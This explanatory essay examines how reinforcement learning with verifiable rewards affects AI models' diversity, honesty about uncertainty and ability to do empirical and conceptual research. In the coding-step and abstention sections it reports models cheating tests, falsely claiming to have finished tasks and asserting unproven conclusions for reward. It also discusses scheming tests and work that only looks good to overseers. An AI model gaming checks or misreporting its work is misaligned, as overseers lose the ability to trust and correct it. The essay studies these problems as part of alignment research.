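*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) addresses the question more directly by measuring diversity at each stage of training. The study used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from every stage. It collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task, including mathematics, stories and questions about contested values, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Preference training here means learning from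 pairs of better and worse responses.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preference training | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained only with RLVR | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from the imitation stage. A checkpoint of Think from just before RLVR would therefore be no more varied than the final version, and recovering the lost variety would require a checkpoint from before the imitation stage.

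RLVR may still be responsible for some of the lost diversity. RL-Zero may have kept its diversity because the training changed it so little. Its versions solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Think was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and one other reasoning model, so it could have inherited the effects of RLVR from them, though Karouzos and colleagues attribute its loss of diversity to the narrow choice of two teachers. RLVR also caused large losses on particular tasks. On the school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

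The stories by Think and Instruct were 63% less diverse than the base model's, but a language model judge rated them better more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were about as diverse as the base model's and no better. The loss of diversity is more worrying on questions about contested values, where Think's answers were 78% less diverse than the base model's. However, the measurement can't show whether any views disappeared, or which ones.

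### Saying "I don't know"

Under the usual RLVR reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right is always worth making. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* connects this incentive with fabrication by OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. o3 fabricated answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Both models are long out of date, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR, since other parts of their training may also have differed.

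Developers can change the incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for "I don't know". If that amount is 0, a model whose answer is right with probability p gets an average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for answering, which is better than saying "I don't know" only when p is above 50%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds questions that can't be answered because some information is missing. On these, the model gets 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and the full 1.0 if it also identifies what is missing. This method requires developers to know in advance which questions are unanswerable, and philosophers often disagree about that.

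RLVR can discourage a model from saying "I don't know" or make it say so far too often, depending on how developers set the reward for that response. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that got about 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered. Abstaining therefore gave a higher average reward than answering only if the reward for abstaining was more than 70% of the reward for a correct answer. The model never ended up refusing most problems in runs below that level, but when the reward for abstaining was high enough, it came to answer at most 20% of new problems.

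Another of their experiments is closer to conceptual research, because it rewarded some claims without checking them. A model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. It received a guaranteed reward for saying that the conclusion followed, even without a proof, but was rewarded for saying that it didn't follow only if it gave a valid demonstration. When the guaranteed reward was clearly higher than what the model could expect from the other answer, it learned to say that the conclusion followed even when it didn't. Yet in one version of the task, the researchers could still read the correct verdict from the model's internal activity, so the model could still work out the answer after training had changed what it said.

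If the same is true of ideas, going back to an earlier checkpoint may be unnecessary. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* also considers this possibility and notes that people can recover some variety by drawing many samples or asking for several different answers at once. It adds that RLVR may make models better at holding a long argument together and checking its steps, which are part of conceptual research. One model could then propose ideas while another, with more of this training, looks for flaws in them.

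Researchers could already test the checkpoint idea on open models such as Olmo 3. The essay suggests using forecasting questions whose outcomes are known and questions with a false premise, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he did not). For philosophy, it proposes that trained philosophers grade the best of many attempts from each checkpoint. They would assess whether the model noticed problems with the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty.

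## Which parts of research can be scored automatically

RLVR can reward only work that a program can score. The argument that RLVR favours empirical research starts from this limit, and its best-known version comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes many attempts, but checking a finished grid is easy. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, and Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses are like this. Anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

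Verifier's law is Wei's name for the idea that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

- objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees which solutions are good
- fast checking, within a few seconds
- scalable checking, which covers many solutions at once
- low noise, meaning that the score closely follows the quality of the solution
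- continuous reward, meaning that the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them

These conditions suit the training algorithm. Fast, scalable checking allows more rollouts, and low noise keeps the rewards for good and bad answers distinct. A continuous reward helps most on hard tasks. If all eight programs in a group fail a pass-or-fail test, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. But if the reward is the share of tests passed, and one program passes six out of ten while the others pass two, the better program gets a positive advantage.

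People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Once someone has written an answer key for a mathematics competition, checking an answer takes little effort, and with a thorough set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it line by line. Preparation has limits, though. A list of famous Dutch footballers would help to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but it could easily omit a correct one.

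Wei's main evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. The record shows that AI learns checkable tasks quickly, but it can't show how much more slowly AI learns other tasks. The "jagged edge" Wei expects, with AI much smarter at checkable tasks, is still a prediction.

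For some research problems, a solution that scores well is all that researchers need. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. AlphaEvolve practises on the unsolved problem itself, so what it learns doesn't have to transfer to other problems, as it usually would in machine learning. Problems like this give the strongest support to the view that AI will advance fastest where it can check its own results.

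In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument (quoted in Willison, 2025). He asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires a way to start a new attempt, enough efficiency to make many attempts, and an automatic reward for each one. Wei's list doesn't include the ability to start over, which matters for research. A model can attempt the same programming problem thousands of times from the same starting point, but nobody can rerun an election to test a different theory of voting or undo the release of a dangerous AI system.

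### One project, step by step

Suppose a team trains a model to admit errors in the code it writes and wants to know whether this makes the model more honest about its work in general. This project is empirical and has a measurable result. The table applies Wei's conditions to the best available check for each step.

| Step | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
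| Choosing the question | No | No | No | No | No |
| Framing the hypothesis | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Designing the experiment | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Writing the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Running the experiment | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Interpreting the result | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weighing it with other evidence | No | No | No | No | No |

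**Choosing the question.** The team could have studied flattery instead, or built a better test of honesty. Experts would disagree about which project is most valuable, and it might take years to find out. Even then, the outcome would be an unreliable measure of the question's value, because a good question can produce no useful results if the team does the work badly.

A program can check whether a team has stated its hypothesis precisely enough to test, but not whether the team has defined its terms in the way that matters. In a study of honesty, for example, "honesty" might mean only making no false statements, or it might also include volunteering bad news. The best way to check the hypothesis itself is to run the whole experiment.

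**Designing the experiment.** Software can confirm that an experiment has a comparison group and a large enough sample. Mistakes that nobody expects are much harder to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden goal, and puts the word "scheming" in the name of the test file. The model under test could read the name and learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

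**Writing the code** is the step that comes closest to meeting all five conditions, and RLVR already trains models on it directly. But tests can miss errors, and a model may cheat to pass them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own results on coding tasks that have no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Newer models have since replaced both.

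**Running the experiment.** Suppose the share of reports containing a false claim falls from 20% to 8%. That share is an objective measure, and an agent could be rewarded for lowering it. The difficulty is that each attempt takes time and computing power. Carlsmith warns that some alignment experiments could become very expensive. For example, if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce scheming models, researchers might have to compare many different ways of pretraining.

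The fall of 12 percentage points may mean that the model has become more honest, has learned to recognise this kind of test, or says less about its work and so makes fewer claims of any kind. A program can calculate how likely such a fall would be by chance, but someone has to think of the rival explanations before anyone can test them.

Finally, the team has to decide how much it can infer from the result about a more capable model, given what else is known about such models. There is no answer key for this judgment, and experts may disagree even after reading the same studies.

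Most steps of an empirical project therefore fail most of the conditions. Counting steps exaggerates the problem, because some steps take much less time than others, and Leike's team spends little of its time on decisions of taste. But the steps depend on one another, so even perfect code adds nothing if the experiment measures the wrong thing.

A purely conceptual project has no equivalent of coding and running experiments. Working out whether it would be wrong to create an AI that enjoys servitude, for example, consists almost entirely of framing the question and interpreting and weighing arguments. RLVR therefore can't help directly with this project as it can with an empirical one.

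### Two meanings of the claim

Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean research that is hard to evaluate. In that sense, the claim that RLVR favours empirical research is nearly true by definition, because RLVR needs an automatic check and conceptual research generally lacks one. The exceptions are small pieces of conceptual work that people have made checkable, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from given premises. The claim is then only about what developers can reward directly, and the resulting model could still be good or bad at philosophy.

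The skill a model gains on research steps that a program can check may carry over to steps that no program can score, such as interpreting an experiment. A model that learns to solve long mathematics problems may get better at keeping track of assumptions and noticing contradictions, and it would need both to interpret results.

There is also reason to expect uneven transfer. An RLVR task comes with a chosen question and a fixed standard of success, so the model gets plenty of practice at finding answers but almost none at deciding that a question is badly framed or not worth asking. If skills transfer mainly to steps that resemble the training, interpretation should improve more than the choice of question. Only experiments that measure transfer can show whether this happens.

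In the essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that, as he understood it, developers trained reasoning models on problems with known answers and hoped the models would reason just as well where nobody knew the answer. He thought this had worked to some extent for new problems in science and mathematics, but he was much less sure about fields with no external standard, such as moral philosophy, military strategy and law.

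### Does ordinary science need conceptual skill?

Some commenters on Carlsmith's essay objected to his division between normal science and conceptual research. One, probably the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argued that normal science depends heavily on conceptual thinking. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal one another, and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

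Repeating the measurements would not have resolved the conflict, because both numbers might come out the same again. The commenter explained that the shorter figure measured something else. Researchers had timed how quickly the chemical cleared from the gap between cells and assumed that most of it was being reabsorbed, when most of it was drifting out. A scientist who trusted only measurements might conclude that results in biology vary with the method used, and never notice the false assumption. Wentworth suspects that such mistakes are common in AI research too. When he reads an empirical machine learning paper, he assumes by default that the researchers aren't measuring what they think they are.

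The commenter concluded that experimental feedback alone won't produce a good AI scientist, unless training on it also happens to improve conceptual thinking. Carlsmith replied that this would still count as normal science in his sense, because biologists could probably design an experiment to test whether the shorter figure measured drift. Developers could then reward an AI for proposing insights that pass such tests.

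The commenter's answer exposes a weakness in that plan. Suppose you ask an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea. If it names one, you can usually check whether the idea matters, but if it says the paper looks fine, you can't check that nothing is missing. A verifier can reward the insights a model finds, but it has no list of the ones the model missed. A model could therefore collect rewards for many small corrections and still miss the false assumption that a whole field relies on.

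Another commenter suggested a lower standard, where the AI raises the considerations it already understands, or misses little more than human researchers do. Developers could test for this by planting known errors in papers, though a model that finds those might still miss the kinds of errors nobody has thought of. Carlsmith did not think the difficulty was specific to alignment. An AI asked for a better language model design might also miss the best idea, but people can still test whatever it suggests. He was looking for reasons why alignment research would be harder to automate than other research, and he thought general doubts about reinforcement learning were not enough.

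Byrnes objected to Carlsmith's categories and thought he should have spoken only of progress that is easy or hard to verify. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but said that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make progress easier to verify.

Byrnes bases his objection on the view that people can judge a scientific idea by gathering new evidence or by discernment, his word for the sense that an idea is plausible and fits what they already know. He thinks scientists with good discernment often work out the truth from hints and indirect evidence, and that later experiments serve partly to convince everyone else. Defenders of plate tectonics, for example, could keep collecting evidence from the ocean floor until their opponents gave up. Philosophers can't gather evidence like this, which is why Byrnes thinks bad philosophical ideas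 can survive indefinitely.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* compares evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Scientists need discernment to decide which evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and some have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others. It also points out that mathematicians built up their field without proof checkers, and that their discernment improved with practice even though nothing outside them supplied the right answers. If this is right, an AI that learned only from external checks could still make discoveries, but it would need many more experiments than a good scientist. Running that many is feasible in software, where an experiment may take seconds, but would be prohibitively expensive in clinical trials.

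The exchange also gives a reason for optimism. If ordinary science needs conceptual thinking, companies that want to sell AI scientists will have to train them to do it, whether or not the companies care about philosophy. Carlsmith agreed that this commercial pressure would exist, but expected it to help more with alignment research that resembles biology or physics than with work that resembles philosophy or futurism.

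Demand doesn't guarantee that a method exists, though, and the same reasoning leads to a prediction that could count against either side. The commenter who raised the objection expected that if heavy reinforcement learning fails to make AI good at conceptual work, it will also fail to make AI very good at normal science. If an AI trained mainly on checkable tasks chose good scientific questions and spotted false assumptions, that would be evidence that this kind of skill does carry over.

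### Answers that arrive later

Some work that can't be checked now can be checked later. A company's strategy may be hard to evaluate when someone proposes it, but six months later its predictions have come true or failed. Forecasts can be scored once the event happens or the deadline passes. Developers can sometimes avoid this wait by asking a model about past events that took place after its training data ends, then scoring the answers immediately.

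For most strategies, waiting for the outcome produces a much weaker reward than a software test does. Carlsmith notes that training on distant outcomes is slow and that there are few examples to learn from. The outcomes are also noisy, since a bad strategy can succeed by luck. Waiting comes closer to meeting Wei's condition of objective truth but gives up two others, speed and scale.

One commenter doubted that this matters much, because people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings. The commenter imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising a reward once it had turned the money into $1 billion, with a year's delay to check for anything illegal. The AI's owner would not need to understand the business plan. But the example assumes that the AI can already make and carry out long-term plans. A distant reward might get the AI to use that ability, but giving it the ability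 in the first place is the harder problem.

Other work yields no useful answer even after years, or its only decisive test is too dangerous to run. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), calls tasks of the second kind "unsafe to verify". For example, the most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, who may die if it fails. Researchers therefore start with cells in a dish, but the cells may respond differently from a person.

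Griffin argues that the trade-off between direct tests and safe ones is milder in research on making AI more capable. A developer can train an AI to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and later judge it by the value of a company it runs. Each test is more direct than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk, but an irresponsible company could survive several failures. Similarly, nobody can immediately tell whether an idea for improving language models is good, but the idea will eventually raise benchmark scores or fail to.

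Alignment research has no equally direct test that is safe, so researchers must rely on less direct measures, including whether the research looks good to human readers. Griffin thinks much depends on how much experiments on present models reveal about far more capable ones, and on whether AI progress stays gradual. If each generation of models differs only slightly from the last, the current generation's behaviour is a fairly direct test of the methods for the next. A sudden jump would remove that check when developers needed it.

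### Using empirical research to automate conceptual research

Carlsmith proposes starting with the alignment research that people can evaluate well. Once AI can do empirical alignment research at the level of top human experts, developers would use huge amounts of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work, and then automate the conceptual work too. The speed of AI makes this urgent. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes a future in which very large numbers of AIs advance capabilities while safety research still depends on slow human researchers. Developers would then have to hold capabilities back severely or accept the danger.

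The automated researchers would work on two kinds of evaluation. Some would improve ways of judging a piece of work, for instance by comparing methods of dividing a hard question into easier ones. Others would study the AI that produced the work. They might examine its internal activity for signs of deception, or measure how well its behaviour on tasks that people can check predicts its behaviour on harder ones.

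For example, suppose people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that training on the levels people can check will also work for level 3. One commenter saw a flaw in applying this to alignment research. A model might learn to produce either good work or work that only looks good to people, and the two could be indistinguishable at the levels people can judge and differ only at the level they can't.

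Carlsmith concedes that these experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people agree less about what counts as good work. His later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* adds that philosophy, especially ethics, may be hard to evaluate even compared with other conceptual research, and that it may depend partly on human values instead of having objectively correct answers. But he is aiming for research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier to evaluate than the work of a superintelligence.

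Bowkis and colleagues reply that even the empirical stage depends on judgements that are hard to supervise. Developers can't safely test the advanced AI directly, so they use proxies such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the proxy results imply about the advanced AI, and a mistake in that judgement can make sound experiments misleading.

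Combining the evidence is just as difficult. The ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models behave might each report one test that a safe model passes 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. A pass is twice as likely if the model is safe, so ten independent passes multiply the odds that it is safe by 2^10, or 1,024. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%.

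Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case an unsafe model passes every test as often as a safe one. The passes then multiply the odds by only

1 / (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9

and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it. An AI that produced all ten papers might make no mistake in any of them, and a developer who treated them as independent would still underestimate the risk more than ninetyfold.

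In practice, nobody knows the right numbers or all the links between studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be especially prone to hidden links, because copies of one model share the same training and may share blind spots. Developers could ask an AI to pick a few decisive papers, which would leave fewer links to consider, but then they would have to trust its choice.

Much of the disagreement with Carlsmith is about how far to rely on science's track record. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fields like physics succeeded largely because later experiments exposed earlier mistakes, and that this has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Since AI developers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, how often individual judgements were right matters more than how well whole fields eventually did. This argument is persuasive, but it is weaker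 if progress is gradual enough for early mistakes to be survivable.

Training directly on human approval would not solve the problem. Where reviewers make systematic errors, it rewards work that contains those errors, and the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues see two leading alternatives. The first is generalisation, in which developers train the AI on a related task that is easier to supervise and hope that the skill carries over. For example, to teach an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since a program can score those predictions.

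An AI could become excellent at predicting the results of a bad test. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, learning to predict their results may teach the AI little about honesty. To confirm that the skill has carried over to the harder task, developers would need either a better way to evaluate that task, which they lacked to begin with, or a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises.

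Scalable oversight is meant to provide that better judgement through procedures, often with help from AI, that let people supervise work they couldn't evaluate unaided. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue over an answer until a person can settle the dispute by judging one crucial step. This helps as long as each step is easier to judge than the whole. But experts may disagree about a step too, such as how much people can learn about one model from an experiment on a different, deliberately dishonest model.

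Putting the steps back together is also difficult. Debate suits a deductive argument, where one false step defeats the conclusion. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may share the same weaknesses, and Bowkis and colleagues say no existing procedure handles this satisfactorily. As the ten papers show, people could judge every finding correctly and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion.

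Both remedies need test cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects finished after a model's training cutoff. The model would receive a project's notes and early results and predict its findings. Researchers could then compare training methods by how much they improve those predictions. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't, to see which procedures help non-experts reach the experts' answers.

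## Where AI's gains have fallen since 2024

### The pattern in 2024

Wei predicted in 2025 that AI would become much better at easily checked tasks than at others. Some of this unevenness was already visible in September 2024, when OpenAI launched o1. OpenAI showed human trainers pairs of unlabelled answers to difficult, open-ended prompts, one from GPT-4o and one from o1-preview, an early version of o1. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. They preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news article about the launch.

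The gains were also uneven among questions that have an answer key. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of advanced science, and OpenAI published the scores by subject:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

GPT-4o scored about the same in physics and biology, and a program can check the answers in both, but o1's gain over GPT-4o was more than four times as large in physics. The biology gain is the least certain because the test has few biology questions, but checkable answers clearly did not guarantee a large gain.

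In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason. Across 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, asking models to reason step by step instead of answering directly raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own experiments with 14 models gave a similar result. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

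Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits an agreed formal system, as 12 × 4 does. One of their non-symbolic examples asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer can be checked against an answer key as easily as a multiplication can, but reasoning step by step gave little or no benefit on questions like it. The benefit was mostly in calculation and formal logic, which cover only some of the problems with checkable answers.

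The models in this study predate o1, so o1-style training can't have caused the pattern, but it may have made the pattern stronger. RLVR teaches a model to make better use of its written reasoning, and in 2024 that reasoning helped mostly with calculation and logic.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Over 2025 the best score rose from 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3, to 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* By September 2026 it had reached 94%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits expecting only 32% by the end of the year, despite being more optimistic than most forecasters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a new model scored 97.6% on the hardest problems, called Tier 4.

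Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, fixed errors in 42% of the problems, which raised scores across the board, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Older and newer scores are therefore not strictly comparable. But GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 83.0% on the corrected Tier 4, so the corrections do not explain Astra's gain over it. AI systems have also solved open problems.

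RLVR should help most in mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 tests something less familiar, using turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on what it could remember between moves. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in one that also preserves its reasoning from move to move. In a run with the second set-up, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

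This is evidence against the idea that AI improves only on the kinds of problem it has practised, because RLVR tasks normally come with a stated goal and here the model had to discover one. But each game still has fixed rules and a goal to discover, and ARC Prize warns that the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The 37-point gap between the set-ups also shows that a score can jump for reasons unrelated to training.

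### One new model on many tests

The table gives some of OpenAI's scores for two successive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks. The last column gives Astra's gain as a percentage of the points Sol had left to gain. On Tier 4, for example, Sol was 17.0 points short of a perfect score and Astra gained 14.6 of them, or 86%.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of remaining points gained |
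|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws) | 78.5% | 100.0% | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 15% |
| HealthBench Professional (health questions) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
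| OpenAI's design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

The top and bottom of the table mostly fit Wei's prediction. Scores rose sharply on tests where a program can check whether an attack works or a mathematical answer is right. The score barely changed on HealthBench Professional, where another language model grades the responses.

The perfect score on ExploitBench may overstate the models' skill, because they may have seen some of its older flaws in training. On a newer version with flaws from June to August 2026, the score still rose sharply, from 5.5% to 39.0%, but remained far from perfect.

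DeepSWE doesn't fit the pattern, because software is easy to check, but the test itself may be the problem. Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.1% and 73.8% on it, yet on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, Astra scored 57.9% and Gemini only 19.1%. When models of such different ability get nearly the same score, the remaining tasks may be faulty or need something that neither model has. HealthBench Professional could have the same problem, so a small gain there doesn't prove that medical advice has barely improved.

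### How long a task AI can finish

The research organisation METR compares fields by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model takes, which is usually much less.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes that doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR estimated many of these figures from overall scores and rough guesses at how long the tasks take people,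 so only the large differences are reliable.

Computer use shows that a field can advance late even when its tasks can be checked automatically. A program can easily confirm that an agent has changed the right setting or saved the right file. But the OSWorld paper, which introduced a test of such tasks, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Scores rose quickly once models improved at this kind of work. According to Epoch AI, the best OSWorld score went from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, reaching about the level that people achieved in the original study.

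These comparisons are old for such a fast-moving field. In May 2026, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its software tasks could no longer give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. The comparisons also leave out most kinds of work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly don't cover.

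The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks. The study used 16 features to measure messiness, including irreversible mistakes and difficulty in telling whether you have succeeded. But a review of the study notes that models improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. This is some evidence that a lack of clear feedback doesn't stop AI from learning, because if it did, performance on messy tasks should have fallen further behind.

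This evidence answers only part of the question, because the researchers could score the results automatically even when the agent might not have been able to tell whether it had succeeded, and developers could have trained on similar tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. That drop shows how far AI lags on work judged this way, but not whether the lag is growing.

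### Forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting provides one of the few good measures of judgement over time. The site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, and by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in the next three quarters. By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points, and by summer to 0.26, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

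The AI team was no closer to the professionals in mid-2025 than in 2024, although mathematics scores were rising fast. Then it almost caught up within a year. The questions change from season to season, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI in summer 2026. But other tests also suggest that AI is catching up. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI probably level with skilled human forecasters on a separate benchmark in July. De Neufville, a forecaster himself, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

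Forecasting requires judgement about messy events, but the outcomes eventually become known, so it fits Wei's account as a field with a slow, noisy check. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that the leading forecasters are usually specialised systems, with general models about six months behind. He describes it as an open problem how well the skill extends to questions such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result will happen, so part of such a forecast can never be checked directly. Conceptual researchers often have to reason about cases like this.

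Persuasion is a clearer exception to the pattern of AI improving most where answers can be checked. A political argument has no answer key, but researchers can measure whether it changes people's minds. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

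The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, so this skill has improved too.

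It is less clear that the AI argued better. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length and gave the debaters extra coaching, the AI's advantage disappeared. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Matching coached champions is still impressive, but persuading people doesn't show that an argument is sound, and conceptual research needs sound arguments.

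Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

Developers can train models directly for persuasion because they can measure its effect. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, a December 2025 study with nearly 77,000 participants found that fine-tuning could make very small models as persuasive as huge commercial ones. This finding does not show whether the leading models became persuasive through such training or through general improvements in knowledge and fluency.

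### Other explanations for the pattern

Even where gains did concentrate in checkable fields, RLVR may not be the cause. Differences in room to improve are another possible explanation, but they can't account for the whole pattern. If they did, the lowest scores would have risen most, and fields with similar scores would have made similar gains. In o1's results, physics and biology started within about two points of each other but did not make similar gains. In Astra's results, HealthBench Professional had 39.5 points left to gain and rose by 2.9, while FrontierMath Tier 4 had 17.0 left and rose by 14.6. Room to improve still matters near the top of a scale, and the true maximum on a graded test may be well below 100%.

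Noisy human graders could also hide progress in open-ended work. Suppose a new model writes the better answer in 80% of pairs, but graders recognise the better answer only 70% of the time. They will prefer the new model in

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

or 62% of pairs, so a large improvement looks modest. Random errors of this kind shrink a preference towards 50% but do not reverse it. They can explain why o1-preview had a smaller lead in some language tasks, but not why graders preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, unless the two were nearly equal and chance decided the result. A consistent bias, such as a taste for GPT-4o's style, could reverse the preference. Nor is noise peculiar to human graders, as the errors in FrontierMath show.

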